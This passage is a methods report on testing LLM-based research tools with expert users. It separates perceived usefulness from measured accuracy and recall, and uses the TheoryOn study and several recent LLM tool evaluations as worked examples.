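# Testing LLM-based research tools with expert users: perceived usefulness and measured accuracy

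## What an applicability check is and what it measures

An applicability check is a study in which practitioners examine or use a product of research and judge whether it matters to their work, whether they can understand it, and whether it fits what they do. The practitioners come from outside the team that made the product. The method comes from information systems research, the field that studies how people and organisations build and use computer systems, and was initially used mostly to check theories and models. Developers can also apply it to research tools that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These tools help researchers find and read published papers, extract data from them and assess their quality.

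An applicability check is an orderly way of collecting expert users' judgments of whether a tool is useful. Suppose a public health researcher spends an hour with an LLM-based research tool. She types in a question from her own work, gets back a dozen papers with a short summary of each, and tells the developers that the tool is very useful. Her verdict is much better evidence that the task was worth doing, that she could work the interface, and that the output looked usable than it is evidence that the summaries are correct. She knows her field, so she would probably have noticed a famous trial with its result reversed. But she could not have read twelve papers closely in an hour, so she took most of the summaries on trust, and nothing on her screen could have shown her the relevant papers that the tool failed to find. The developers need a different measurement to find out whether the summaries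 are correct.

### From "reality check" to applicability check

Applicability checks grew out of a long debate about whether information systems research was useful to people who build and run information systems. In *The Practice of Applicability Checks in Information Systems Research*, Huisman and Conradie review the usual explanations for why it often was not: journals put rigour ahead of relevance, academics have little exposure to practice, and the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

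Rosemann and Vessey (2005), in *Linking Theory and Practice*, proposed a "reality check", in which researchers compare their results with what industry needs. They assumed five barriers to using a finding: practitioners may not have heard of it, understand it, or find it relevant, may get it too late, or may be unable to apply it. To study these barriers, they ran focus groups (moderated group discussions) about William DeLone and Ephraim McLean's much-researched model of what makes an information system successful.

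In 2008 the same two authors turned the idea into a full method and gave it its present name. They define applicability checks as "evaluations by practice" (quoted in Huisman and Conradie) of whatever academics produce or use in their research, from theories and frameworks to technical artefacts. The 2008 version replaces the five barriers with three dimensions of relevance: importance, accessibility and suitability. It relies mainly on focus groups and secondarily on a modified nominal group technique, in which participants write down their own views before pooling and discussing them. Iivari, Hansen and Haj-Bolouri (2018), in *A Framework for Light Reusability Evaluation of Design Principles in Design Science*, count seven steps in the procedure. In one of them, the researchers prepare a document of no more than five pages on the context, aims and expected utility of the work, so that participants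 know what they are judging.

A team can run the check before or after its main study. For a literature tool, an early check might mean showing a mock-up to people who write reviews and asking whether it would solve a problem they have. In a late check, they would try the finished tool. Rosemann and Vessey designed the check as an extra step that leaves the main study's experiments, surveys and statistics unchanged. They wanted to add relevance to rigorous research, and did not offer a focus group's opinion as a substitute for a test. A team that runs only the check therefore has evidence about the tool's relevance but still needs to show that the tool works.

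### Importance, accessibility and suitability

Importance measures whether the product addresses a problem that practitioners have. For example, a tool that extracts sample sizes and outcomes from reports of clinical trials is important to someone who spends weeks copying those numbers into a spreadsheet for systematic reviews, which aim to find and assess every study on a question, but not to a historian who reads three long books a month. Rosemann and Vessey concluded that importance was the most critical of the three dimensions for practice. This seems right, since a better interface doesn't make a tool useful if nobody needs to do the task it was built for.

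Accessibility is whether practitioners can understand the product and, if it is software, operate it. In this literature, the word has little to do with passwords or subscription fees. For example, a literature tool with a slider marked "similarity threshold" is inaccessible if reviewers cannot tell whether moving it to the right returns more or fewer papers.

Suitability is how well a tool fits the way people work. A systematic reviewer usually has to document which databases she searched, with which terms, and on which date. A tool that finds good papers but keeps no record of how it found them may not suit her, even if it is important and easy to use.

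There is some evidence that practitioners judge relevance along these three dimensions. *Leading the Horse to Water* (Klein, Jiang and Saunders, 2006) tested a closely related set, with "applicable" in place of suitability: the topic is important to the reader, the text is clear enough to understand, and the reader can apply it to their own work. Information systems professionals and academic researchers judged abstracts, and in both groups all three qualities were significant indicators of whether people would go on to read the article. However, the study tested only abstracts, and wanting to read a paper is very different from relying on a tool.

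Participants can rate a tool on all three dimensions without checking its answers. Errors can lower the suitability rating only if participants notice them. A tool that invents one reference in ten could therefore score well on all three in a test that lasts an afternoon.

### The method in use

Huisman and Conradie, of North-West University in South Africa, used an applicability check in a study of which factors influence the use and effectiveness of systems development methodologies (set procedures for planning and building software) in health information systems. They held the check early, while they were still developing their theoretical model, and it helped them identify factors that the published literature had not reported. They then estimated the larger model with structural equation modelling, a statistical technique for testing a network of relationships at once. This follows the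 division of labour that Rosemann and Vessey had in mind, in which practitioners help decide what belongs in the model and researchers test it statistically.

They left out the later check because they saw its main purpose as communicating the findings to practitioners, and they preferred to reach a wider audience through conference papers and articles. The drawback is that publishing an article doesn't collect practitioners' judgments of the findings.

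Huisman and Conradie show that an applicability check is workable and can turn up ideas that a literature search misses. They also endorse such checks as a valid and reliable way of assuring relevance, but their evidence does not fully support this. They rely on their own account of the benefits, do not say how many practitioners took part, and had no similar project without a check for comparison.

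Iivari and colleagues wanted a quicker check for a different kind of product, design principles, which are general rules for building a type of system. For example, a rule for LLM research tools might be to show the source passage next to every extracted number. They reviewed 27 papers that proposed such principles and found only two in which members of the intended audience had evaluated the principles directly. To address this, they developed a questionnaire that a practitioner can finish in five to ten minutes, after an introduction of one or two pages.

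The questionnaire keeps accessibility and importance and adds novelty, on the grounds that a principle practitioners already know will not change what they do. It also splits suitability in two, so practitioners judge separately whether they could carry out the principles with the guidance provided and whether doing so would be effective. The criteria run from accessibility to effectiveness, and the order matters because a "no" to any one of them makes the rest irrelevant. The same logic applies to software. If a participant never understood what a literature tool was doing, their rating of its effectiveness is not worth much.

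Practitioners rate "effectiveness", however, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, for instance that a system of this type would increase their productivity, and nobody measures whether it does. Iivari and colleagues say their method relies on subjective perceptions, and they defend practitioners' estimates of a system's advantage as "better than nothing". In their view, a complete evaluation would follow real users in a real organisation over a longer period, and even then so many other things affect performance that it would be extremely difficult to determine the system's own influence. They also acknowledge that they have not evaluated their framework.

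### Four quantities to keep apart

A study can therefore report on effectiveness without measuring any effect. Readers can avoid this confusion by checking which of four quantities a number represents.

| Quantity | Meaning | A typical way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | How often what the tool produces is correct | Score the output against an answer key, a set of correct answers that the team fixes before it sees the output |
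| Assisted performance | How well a person completes a task with the tool | Score the finished work, and compare it with work that people did without the tool |
| Perceived usefulness | How far a user believes that the tool improves their work | Ask users how strongly they agree with a set of statements |
| Actual use | How much people use the tool in their ordinary work | Read the tool's usage logs over weeks or months |

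Output accuracy is easy to confuse with assisted performance, which also depends on how people use the tool. Suppose a tool extracts the sample size from each of 100 papers and gets 90 right. A user who copies the whole column ends up with a table that is 90% correct. Another user who checks every entry against the papers and corrects the errors ends up with a perfect table, though this may take at least as long as extracting the sample sizes by hand.

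When a tool returns a list, such as the papers relevant to a question, a single percentage is not enough to describe its accuracy. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool returned:

precision = relevant items returned / all items returned

recall = relevant items returned / all relevant items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

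Suppose the answer key for a question contains 20 relevant papers. The tool returns 25 papers, and 15 of them are in the key. Precision is 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is 15/20, or 0.75. F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. A tool that returned 5,000 papers, including all 20 relevant ones, would have perfect recall on this question but a precision of 0.004. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.50, while F1 would be about 0.01.

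Irrelevant papers are also easier for a user to notice than missing ones. In the example, a domain expert can see the ten irrelevant papers on the screen and dismiss many of them at a glance, but the five missing papers never appear. After an hour, the public health researcher can therefore judge precision to some extent but can hardly judge recall, unless she already knows the literature well enough to notice that a particular paper is missing.

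Her impression is a matter of perceived usefulness. The information systems researcher Fred Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, defined this as how far a person believes that using a particular system would "enhance his or her job ...". Perceived usefulness is therefore a belief about performance. Davis developed a questionnaire scale for it because most of the subjective measures then in use had not been validated, and nobody knew how their scores related to whether people used a system.

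Davis found that perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use both correlated with usage. For ease of use, the correlation was 0.45 with current usage in one study and 0.59 with future usage in another (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlations for usefulness were stronger. According to *Technology Acceptance Model*, an overview of the theory that Davis built around these scales, the usage figures came from people's own reports of their current use and predictions of their future use. These figures should be interpreted with care, because the same person supplied both the opinion and the usage it was supposed to predict.

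Intentions are an imperfect guide too. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, found that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in people's intentions to use a system after 14 weeks. Intentions correlated with usage at 0.63, which means they accounted for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in use. A later test of the theory, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, replaced self-reports with a record of what people did with an electronic mail system. For this reason, this report lists actual use separately from intentions, which include statements such as "I would use this every week."

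This chain from belief to intention to use does not explicitly include whether the output is correct. That may not matter much for email, because users soon notice when a message fails to arrive. But a wrong summary of a paper can go unnoticed in a literature review for years. Users can therefore rate an LLM research tool highly, and even use it heavily, while it makes many errors that nobody has caught.

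Many recent studies of LLM tools are in effect applicability checks but use the term "expert review" or "user study" instead. These labels don't reliably indicate what was measured. In one expert review, clinicians might score each answer against a treatment guideline, which measures output accuracy. In another, they might rate how helpful they found the answers on a seven-point scale, which measures perceived usefulness. A user study might score people's finished work or only interview them afterwards. To know what a study measured, readers need to check whether its numbers came from an answer key, a finished piece of work, a rating or a log file. The developers of TheoryOn, a search engine for behavioural research, did use the term "applicability check", and they tested accuracy and task performance separately from it.

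## One research tool tested for accuracy, task performance and usefulness

TheoryOn covers behavioural research, where papers usually present a theory as a set of hypotheses linking constructs. Constructs are attributes, such as trust or job satisfaction, that researchers measure with survey questions. Ordinary search engines handle constructs badly because researchers give the same construct different names. For example, "performance expectancy" is the same construct as Davis's "perceived usefulness". In 2019, a Google Scholar search for "perceived usefulness" returned 90,200 results, most of which used the phrase loosely, and such a search can miss papers that use another name. TheoryOn extracts the hypotheses from each paper and draws a diagram of the constructs they link. Users can search for a construct under all its names, or for everything researchers have proposed as its cause or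 effect.

Li, Larsen and Abbasi (2020) measured how accurately the TheoryOn software extracts information, ran a randomised experiment on how well people search with it, collected their ratings, and held an applicability check with a separate group of academics. TheoryOn predates LLM-based research tools, so its extraction scores are out of date, but the study is still useful for showing how much different measurements of a single tool can vary.

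### Extraction accuracy and how errors accumulate

TheoryOn first picks out the sentences in a paper that state hypotheses, then tags the words that name variables (constructs, plus other factors such as gender), and then classifies how the variables are related. For example, one hypothesis in its test material predicts that perceived usefulness will influence men's intention to use a system more strongly than women's. TheoryOn has to recognise this sentence as a hypothesis, tag the two constructs and the words "men" and "women", and work out that gender changes the strength of the effect.

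Two experienced annotators labelled 286 articles from three journals to make an answer key. They found 1,913 hypotheses, 6,020 mentions of variables and 3,135 relations. Li and colleagues used 80% of the labelled material to build and tune the software and the other 20% to test it. They tested each stage alone and then the last two in a pipeline, where each stage works on the output of the one before.

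| What TheoryOn extracted | F1, stage tested alone | F1, in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 95% | – |
| Variables | 77% | 71% |
| Relations | 85% | 69% |

The scores fall in the pipeline because errors in earlier stages carry over to later ones. If TheoryOn misses a hypothesis, it cannot tag the variables in it. TheoryOn found 94% of hypotheses, and its variable-tagging step found 76% of variables when tested alone. Multiplying the two gives an expected recall of about 72% for variables in the pipeline, close to the measured 70%.

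Relations are more exposed to earlier mistakes, since TheoryOn has to get at least two variables right before it can relate them. If mistakes at each stage were independent, recall for relations would be about 0.94 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.81, or 44%. Measured recall was 65%, so the mistakes probably overlapped, with the same awkwardly worded sentences causing mistakes at several stages.

*Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey of similar systems, explains that a strict pipeline also cannot use later information to correct an earlier mistake. LLMs can avoid this problem by extracting variables and relations in a single step. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) found that the single-step method did slightly better than a two-stage one, and suggested that this was because it avoided passing errors from one stage to the next.

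However, extra stages seem to be worth having if they come with a way to catch the errors they introduce. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) describes a multi-stage LLM pipeline for materials science. Splitting the work into stages helped the model find more values but also made it report more values that were not in the papers. Adding source tracking, which ties each value to the text it came from, brought precision for complete records to 0.89 and recall to 0.97, both better than with a single pass.

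Testing each stage with correct input is also a good way to find where an LLM-based tool goes wrong. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) gave four small or fairly old LLMs a finding from a paper's abstract and had them extract the matching hypothesis, then the statistical evidence for it, from the body of the paper. With the best automatic method for selecting paragraphs, the average F1 was 0.50 for hypotheses and 0.29 for evidence. When the researchers supplied the right paragraph, these rose to 0.73 and 0.52. Better paragraph selection would therefore help with both, but the models would still get a lot of the evidence wrong.

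These scores are not comparable with TheoryOn's 95% for hypotheses, because the LLMs had to find the one hypothesis that matched a particular finding, while TheoryOn only had to recognise hypotheses. Many hypotheses begin with a label such as "H1".

TheoryOn was weakest at tagging variables, and LLMs can have similar trouble. In *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs identified the right type of relation in 56% to 60% of cases, but scores were 20 to 25 percentage points lower when the models also had to mark exactly which words the relation connected.

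### The experiment with 52 doctoral students

Li and colleagues tested whether people search better with TheoryOn, which extraction scores don't measure. They randomly assigned 52 doctoral students in information systems and organisational behaviour to TheoryOn (18 students), Google Scholar (17) or EBSCOhost (17), a journal search service that many university libraries use. All three groups searched articles published from 1990 to 2009 in the same three journals.

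The students had up to four hours for four tasks, all of them about the technology acceptance model, the theory that Davis built around perceived usefulness:

- find constructs that mean the same as perceived usefulness (the answer key had 123)
- find articles that contain both perceived usefulness and trust (10)
- find the proposed causes (95) and effects (55) of perceived usefulness
- find articles whose theories could extend the model (39), and draw the extended model.

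A team of nine prepared the answer key, including two experienced faculty members and four research assistants who had each spent at least 500 hours extracting constructs from articles. Two groups independently judged what belonged in the key, and the group with the faculty members settled disagreements.

The table shows average precision followed by average recall, in percent.

| Task | TheoryOn | EBSCOhost | Google Scholar |
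|---|---|---|---|
| Constructs with the same meaning | 95 / 27 | 82 / 16 | 89 / 18 |
| Articles with both constructs | 77 / 44 | 72 / 25 | 51 / 35 |
| Causes | 86 / 29 | 72 / 13 | 72 / 13 |
| Effects | 80 / 24 | 69 / 16 | 82 / 16 |
| Articles that extend the model | 77 / 25 | 62 / 16 | 63 / 10 |

TheoryOn users had higher recall than both of the other groups on every task. They usually had higher precision too, although two of the ten precision comparisons showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that TheoryOn helped, especially because the other two groups had more experience with search engines. But the four tasks correspond to TheoryOn's four main functions, so the experiment shows that TheoryOn outperforms general search engines at the tasks it was designed for and provides little evidence about the rest of a literature review.

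Recall was still low. The average TheoryOn user found about 34 of the 123 constructs with the same meaning as perceived usefulness, yet Li and colleagues refer to "high recalls" in their discussion. They also write that TheoryOn could reduce false negatives (correct items that users missed) by up to 158%, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%. The figure seems to be the relative increase in recall on the last task, from 9.8% with Google Scholar to 25.4% with TheoryOn. The share of articles that users missed on that task fell from about 90% to 75%, a reduction of about 17%.

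### How users filter a tool's errors

Students using TheoryOn were more precise than the tool itself but had lower recall. Their answers were 77% to 95% correct, while 71% of the variables and 74% of the relations that TheoryOn extracted in the pipeline test were correct. The students found 24% to 44% of the items in the answer key, while the software found 70% of the variables and 65% of the relations.

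This is because the user is in effect another stage in the pipeline, and can remove wrong items much more easily than add missing ones. Suppose there are 100 correct constructs to find. The tool extracts 70 of them and 28 wrong ones, so its precision is 71% and its recall is 70%. A user has time to look at half of the list, or 35 correct constructs and 14 wrong ones. She rejects 12 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2 of the correct ones. That leaves 33 correct and 2 wrong, so her precision is 94% and her recall is 33%.

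In general, if users rely only on the tool:

user's recall = tool's recall × share of the correct items it extracted that the user reaches and keeps

The tool's recall is therefore a ceiling. However careful the user in the example is, she cannot get above 70% without searching somewhere else.

Li and colleagues offer much the same explanation. It is probably right, but they do not report how many wrong results the students saw and rejected, so the experiment doesn't test it directly. The comparison is also loose, because the extraction scores cover all the variables in a sample of papers, while the students' scores cover a few questions about one theory. A search engine that puts its best matches first will also raise the precision of anyone who stops reading early, even if they reject nothing.

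The Google Scholar group's results are further evidence that people can filter well. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.13% of Google Scholar's results were relevant across 14 systematic reviews, yet the students who used Google Scholar submitted answers that were 51% to 89% correct. Their searches differed from those in the reviews, but the gap is so large that the students must have done most of the filtering themselves.

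Lack of time explains only part of the low recall. The students had up to an hour to search for constructs with the same meaning, but reported spending an average of 42 minutes. Many seem to have stopped because they thought they had found enough. The average covers the whole experiment, so some students may still have run out of time.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result in a legal setting. Reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. An AI assistant improved their precision in rejecting defective cases and, to a lesser extent, their recall.

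But developers should not assume that expert users will catch most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors. They caught about the same share of the omissions, perhaps because a doctor has a fair idea of what a reply to a patient should cover.

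Omissions can be the main weakness of LLM-based tools. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested LLMs on extracting data for meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many studies. All the models had high precision but poor recall, so users who filter such a tool's output are mostly checking data that is already correct.

### Ratings of usefulness and intention to use

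The students rated their tool's usefulness after each task and again at the end, when they also rated its ease of use and their intention to use it in future. They used a seven-point scale for all ratings.

| Average rating | TheoryOn | EBSCOhost | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for constructs with the same meaning | 6.11 | 5.21 | 5.37 |
| Usefulness for articles with both constructs | 5.90 | 5.44 | 4.82 |
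| Usefulness for causes and effects | 6.44 | 4.85 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness for extending the model | 5.67 | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| Usefulness overall | 5.92 | 5.01 | 4.25 |
| Ease of use | 6.21 | 5.47 | 5.78 |
| Intention to use | 5.57 | 4.84 | 6.57 |

TheoryOn users rated their tool 5.92 out of 7 for overall usefulness, although they found less than half of what they were looking for on every task. The tool did help them more than the alternatives would have, and the ratings correctly ranked it first. But the ratings were a poor guide to how complete the results were. Students gave their highest rating to the search for causes and effects, where they found 29% and 24% of the items, and a lower rating to the search for articles with both constructs, where they found 44%. They rated each task as soon as they finished it, so they had little to judge by except how the search had felt.

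Oddly, Google Scholar had the lowest rating for overall usefulness but the highest for intention to use. Li and colleagues describe TheoryOn's result on intention as "marginally significant" and suggest that students found it hard to predict whether they would use a tool that was not yet public. Their account fits the comparison with EBSCOhost, where TheoryOn was 0.73 points ahead, but not the comparison with Google Scholar, where TheoryOn was a full point behind and the difference was not significant.

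The average and standard deviation published for Google Scholar, 6.57 and 2.24, cannot both be right. If 17 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 average 6.57, nearly all of them have to be close to 7, so their standard deviation cannot be above about 1.6. The result is not reliable until readers know which figure is wrong. A high score would have an obvious explanation, because doctoral students already use Google Scholar all the time and expect to go on doing so.

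Some of the significance tests are also doubtful. TheoryOn's lead over Google Scholar on ease of use has a published t statistic of 2.14, just above the significance threshold of about 2.03, but recalculating it from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 1.3. TheoryOn's lead over EBSCOhost on finding articles with both constructs also falls below the threshold when recalculated (about 1.5 instead of 2.14), as does its lead over Google Scholar on extending the model (about 1.7 instead of 2.42). Its leads in overall usefulness remain significant when recalculated.

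Li and colleagues also report that more than 4,000 people ran about 17,500 different construct searches over 12 months, with an average session of nearly five and a half minutes. That is wide interest for a prototype that spread by word of mouth, but it comes to only about four different searches per person.

### The applicability check with ten academics

For the applicability check, Li and colleagues recruited ten academics through a mailing list and paid each of them $100. Five were full professors, four were associate professors and one was an assistant professor. On average they had 17 years of academic experience and had published 27 journal articles. The check had five parts:

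1. a survey about how they look for information and which software they use
2. a one-hour group session in which they listed the steps of that process, before they knew anything about TheoryOn
3. a one-hour introduction to TheoryOn with hands-on use, followed by an evening in which they could try the tasks from the student experiment
4. a second survey, on ease of use, usefulness and intention to use
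5. a one-hour group session about which of their steps TheoryOn could support.

The group sessions used a version of the nominal group technique, a way of collecting ideas from a small group. Its structure prevents one confident speaker from deciding what the group thinks. McMillan, King and Tully (2016) describe the classic form in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*. Participants first spend up to 20 minutes writing down their ideas in silence. They then take turns to state one idea at a time, without discussion, until nobody has anything new to add. Next, the group clarifies the ideas and merges similar ones. Finally, each person privately ranks their favourites, often five, and the facilitator adds up the scores.

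The version in the TheoryOn study was looser. In the last session, the academics worked in two groups. They spent 10 minutes writing down their thoughts alone and 15 minutes discussing them, while one member of each group took notes to present to everyone. Li and colleagues do not describe turn-taking or a vote. This is reasonable for collecting ideas, and Rosemann and Vessey also recommended a modified version. Without a vote, though, there is no record of how many of the ten academics held each view, so Li and colleagues can report only that "some participants" thought TheoryOn would help experienced researchers or peer reviewers.

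The groups also mixed people of different ranks. McMillan and colleagues warn that less powerful participants may not feel able to contradict more powerful ones, so organisers usually group people of similar status.

The check suggested where in a researcher's work the tool belongs, which an experiment with fixed tasks cannot show because the experimenters have already decided where to use it. The two groups listed 14 steps in looking for information, from formulating a problem to building an argument. In the first survey, the academics had named eight steps that at least one of them did without any software, such as screening papers and extracting data from them. They thought TheoryOn would help most with processing papers they had already found and would particularly suit people entering a new field.

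Nine of the ten participants completed the second survey, and their average intention to use the tool was 5.67. Two were noticeably less keen than the rest. One no longer did research of this kind, and the other had said at the start that they were not comfortable reviewing literature on constructs. Neither reason is a complaint about the software, but they help to explain the ratings and to define who the tool is for.

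The summary of the check in the main paper includes 14 quotations from participants, all favourable. The criticisms are in the appendix. One person found TheoryOn "not very easy to use for me yet", and another could not tell what the colours in the diagrams meant. Others raised concerns about password security or wanted more journals. Participants made these comments in the individual survey. Nobody criticised the interface when Li and colleagues asked about it in the final group session, so a team that held only that session would have missed the problems with the interface.

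One academic in that session pointed out that TheoryOn makes errors because it relies on machine learning, and asked for a way to correct them and share the corrections. So at least one participant had noticed wrong output. But Li and colleagues did not report scores for the academics' answers to the search tasks, and only two of the ten academics completed all four tasks, so the number of errors they overlooked is unknown.

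Several of the favourable quotations are about speed, such as "TheoryOn really speeds up everything!" These are the impressions of experienced researchers, but nobody timed their work with and without TheoryOn. Similar comments from more academics would make it more certain that people find TheoryOn fast, but would not show how much time it saves.

The academics also remarked that Google Scholar gave them more coverage and TheoryOn more precision. In the experiment, TheoryOn users had higher recall than Google Scholar users on every task, but the students in all three groups had to stay within the same three journals, so Google Scholar's much larger collection did not help them. The academics' remark may be the better guide for a researcher who wants the whole literature, because TheoryOn cannot return papers from journals it does not include, and the experiment's recall figures leave out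 those papers.

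## Choosing the experts, their materials and the comparison tool

The ten academics in the TheoryOn applicability check all tried search tasks that the developers had written, rather than searching for papers on their own projects, so they had to guess whether the results would be helpful. They also had no second tool to compare TheoryOn with. Their average rating of 5.67 out of 7 is hard to interpret without knowing how they would rate the tool they already use.

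### Who counts as an external expert

An external expert must come from outside the development team and know the subject that the tool is used on. Expertise is largely specific to a topic. A fourth-year doctoral student may know the literature on her thesis topic better than her professor does, but be a beginner in a neighbouring field. Teams should therefore screen people on their knowledge of the topic they will work on, not only on their job title.

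Most teams judge expertise by publications. In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that critiques research ideas against published papers. They accepted people at PhD level or above and verified that each had published at least one paper in their field. In *ResearchCube*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for at least two peer-reviewed publications and two active research directions. Such rules are easy to apply, but the people who qualify are still mostly junior computer scientists. All 11 of Ding and colleagues' participants were master's or PhD students in computing or related fields.

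Kambhamettu, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) deliberately sought mainly early-career researchers for *LitPivot*, reasoning that senior researchers already know much of the literature. That is reasonable if the tool is for early-career researchers, but their ratings are weak evidence of what a professor would think of it. Moussa and colleagues recruited more widely, with eight computer scientists, four neuroscientists, four chemists and two ecologists. Two ecologists are enough to reveal that a tool fails badly in ecology, but too few to show that it works there.

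People who took part in earlier rounds of design are not really external either, because the developers have already changed the tool to suit them. *OMAKASE* (Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive versions of a research assistant, and nobody in the final evaluation had taken part in the earlier rounds.

### Recruiting people who are not already enthusiasts

People who like AI tools are the most likely to accept an invitation to try a new one. Moussa and colleagues recruited through X and the email lists of graduate departments, and their participants rated their own use of AI for research at 7.2 out of 10 on average. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores. The LitPivot study recruited through professional networks and social media. Of its 17 participants, 9 always or frequently used AI to develop ideas, 2 rarely did, and none said they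 never did.

Enthusiasm for AI distorts a comparison between two AI tools less than it distorts a single tool's score. If someone gives every AI tool an extra point, the difference between the two tools stays the same. Moussa and colleagues make roughly this argument, and it holds for their study because they compared two AI tools and hid which was which. It would not hold for a comparison between an AI tool and Google Scholar, because only the AI tool would get the extra point.

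There are several ways to get a more typical sample:

- Recruit through departments, libraries or professional societies, and not through the developers' own followers.
- Lead the invitation with the task ("a study of how researchers find papers") and explain the AI in the consent form.
- Pay properly, so that people who are not curious about the tool still have a reason to come.
- Ask about AI use in the screening survey and reserve some places for people who rarely use it.
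- Record how many people declined, and why.

The materials a study requires can also keep people from taking part. Some researchers interested in the Omakase study could not join because their organisations did not allow them to share research documents. A study that requires unpublished drafts will tend to exclude people with industrial partners or confidential data, who may also be the people least able to use such a tool at work.

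Ding and colleagues published a short description of how each participant already used generative AI. This information takes very little effort to report and is important for interpreting their results.

### Own materials

Omakase reads a researcher's project document and identifies the questions the project raises. It sends them to a deep research system, an LLM-based tool that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. Omakase then condenses the reports into short suggestions. Siangliulue and colleagues asked 11 researchers to submit the current version and an earlier version of a document from an active project.

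Omakase generated questions from both the current draft and the old one. Participants rated a shuffled list of 23 to 30 questions, without knowing which draft each came from, on whether they were relevant and a priority at the project's current stage. Questions from the current draft averaged 5.28 out of 7, and those from the old draft averaged 4.63. The old draft is a clever comparison because it changes only the age of the information and keeps the person and project the same.

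Participants also compared Omakase's suggestions with the deep research answers behind them. The answers were much longer, so each participant picked the two sections from each that looked most useful. Siangliulue and colleagues compared the suggestion first with the more promising section, which took about as much effort to read, and then with whichever of the two scored higher.

| Average rating out of 7 | Omakase suggestion | One section | Better of two sections |
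|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 6.01 | 4.15 | 4.75 |
| Relevant | 5.87 | 5.22 | no significant difference |
| Timely | 5.50 | 4.88 | no significant difference |

These figures come from ten participants, excluding one who had submitted the drafts in the wrong order. Omakase still leads on actionability in the tougher comparison, but this is the least surprising result, since its developers designed it to turn reports into actions. Its lead on relevance and timeliness disappeared once participants read a second section.

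The participants' comments show why it is worth the trouble to have experts test a tool on their own materials. One noticed that Omakase had confused "multi-session", a key concept in the project, with "multi-turn". Another saw that it was treating a briefly explored and abandoned topic as current. A third traced some puzzling suggestions to plans that were no longer in the latest draft. An outsider would probably have found all of these suggestions sensible.

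Participants' projects differ in difficulty, which can distort the comparison. If one participant uses the new tool in a field with thousands of papers and another uses the comparison tool in a field with twenty, a difference in their ratings may come entirely from the fields. Siangliulue and colleagues dealt with this by having each participant rate both kinds of output for the same question.

Reading a detailed critique of her idea affects how an expert reads a second one, so Moussa and colleagues gave each idea to only one system. Their 18 experts each wrote up to four ideas of their own and received an evaluation of each idea from either ScholarEval or OpenAI Deep Research. Across 46 evaluations, the experts rated ScholarEval's usefulness at 7.80 out of 10 and Deep Research's at 6.56. They also reported more new citations that they would use from ScholarEval (2.66 on average, against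 1.09).

With this design, some of the difference could arise because one system happened to get better ideas. Moussa and colleagues found no significant difference in how detailed participants considered their ideas to be. This is reassuring, but the check did not cover how good the ideas were or how much literature existed on them.

They also let participants submit ideas they had already published. This is a good way to include people who cannot share current work, but a literature tool may then find the participant's own paper and report that the idea already exists. Their interface had a field for a literature cutoff date, which can prevent this.

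### Standard materials

LitPivot helps researchers revise an idea by finding related papers and suggesting changes based on them. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave their 17 participants standard starting ideas, because participants' own ideas would have been at different stages. One starting idea was to build a dataset of biomedical claims, each with the chain of citations a reader has to follow to verify it. Each participant had 30 minutes to develop one idea with LitPivot and another 30 minutes to develop a different idea with a chatbot that answered questions about papers. Both tools used the same set of about 100 papers.

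Two raters, who did not know which tool had produced which idea, judged how well each final idea was grounded in the literature. Ideas from LitPivot averaged 5.18 out of 7, compared with 2.59 for ideas from the chatbot. This is better evidence that the tool changed the finished work than any of the Omakase ratings, because the gap is large and the starting point was shared.

But the participants did not plan to carry out these ideas. They adopted half of LitPivot's suggestions word for word, edited most of the others, and rejected only 4.4%. Researchers might be more selective about a project they expected to spend the next two years on.

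To see how people would use LitPivot on real work, Kambhamettu and colleagues invited five of the participants back for 30 minutes with their own ideas. One decided that her planned contribution was too incremental and replaced it, and four said they would use the tool again for research writing. This shows that LitPivot can be used on real projects, but not that it beats a chatbot on them, because the second study had no comparison tool and people who come back for another session probably liked the first one.

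In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) had the same researchers use one tool on both kinds of material. The tool, also called Agent Laboratory, is a set of LLM agents that review literature, run machine learning experiments and write a paper, with a researcher giving feedback at each stage. The study used OpenAI's o1-mini, so its scores are out of date, but the differences between the two kinds of topic are still interesting.

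| Average rating | Own topic | Preselected topic |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for their research (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Likely to continue using it (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Easy to use (out of 5) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Paper, rated by the participant (out of 10) | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| Paper, rated by other researchers (out of 10) | 4.25 | 4.5 |

Participants found the tool more useful on their own topics and preferred its papers on those topics, while other researchers slightly preferred its papers on preselected topics. This would make sense if people are generous to work on subjects they care about. However, the averages all fall on quarter points, as they would with only four participants, and a gap of 0.25 would then amount to one point from one person. The results suggest a bias to look out for, but they are far from enough to measure it.

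### An unfamiliar field

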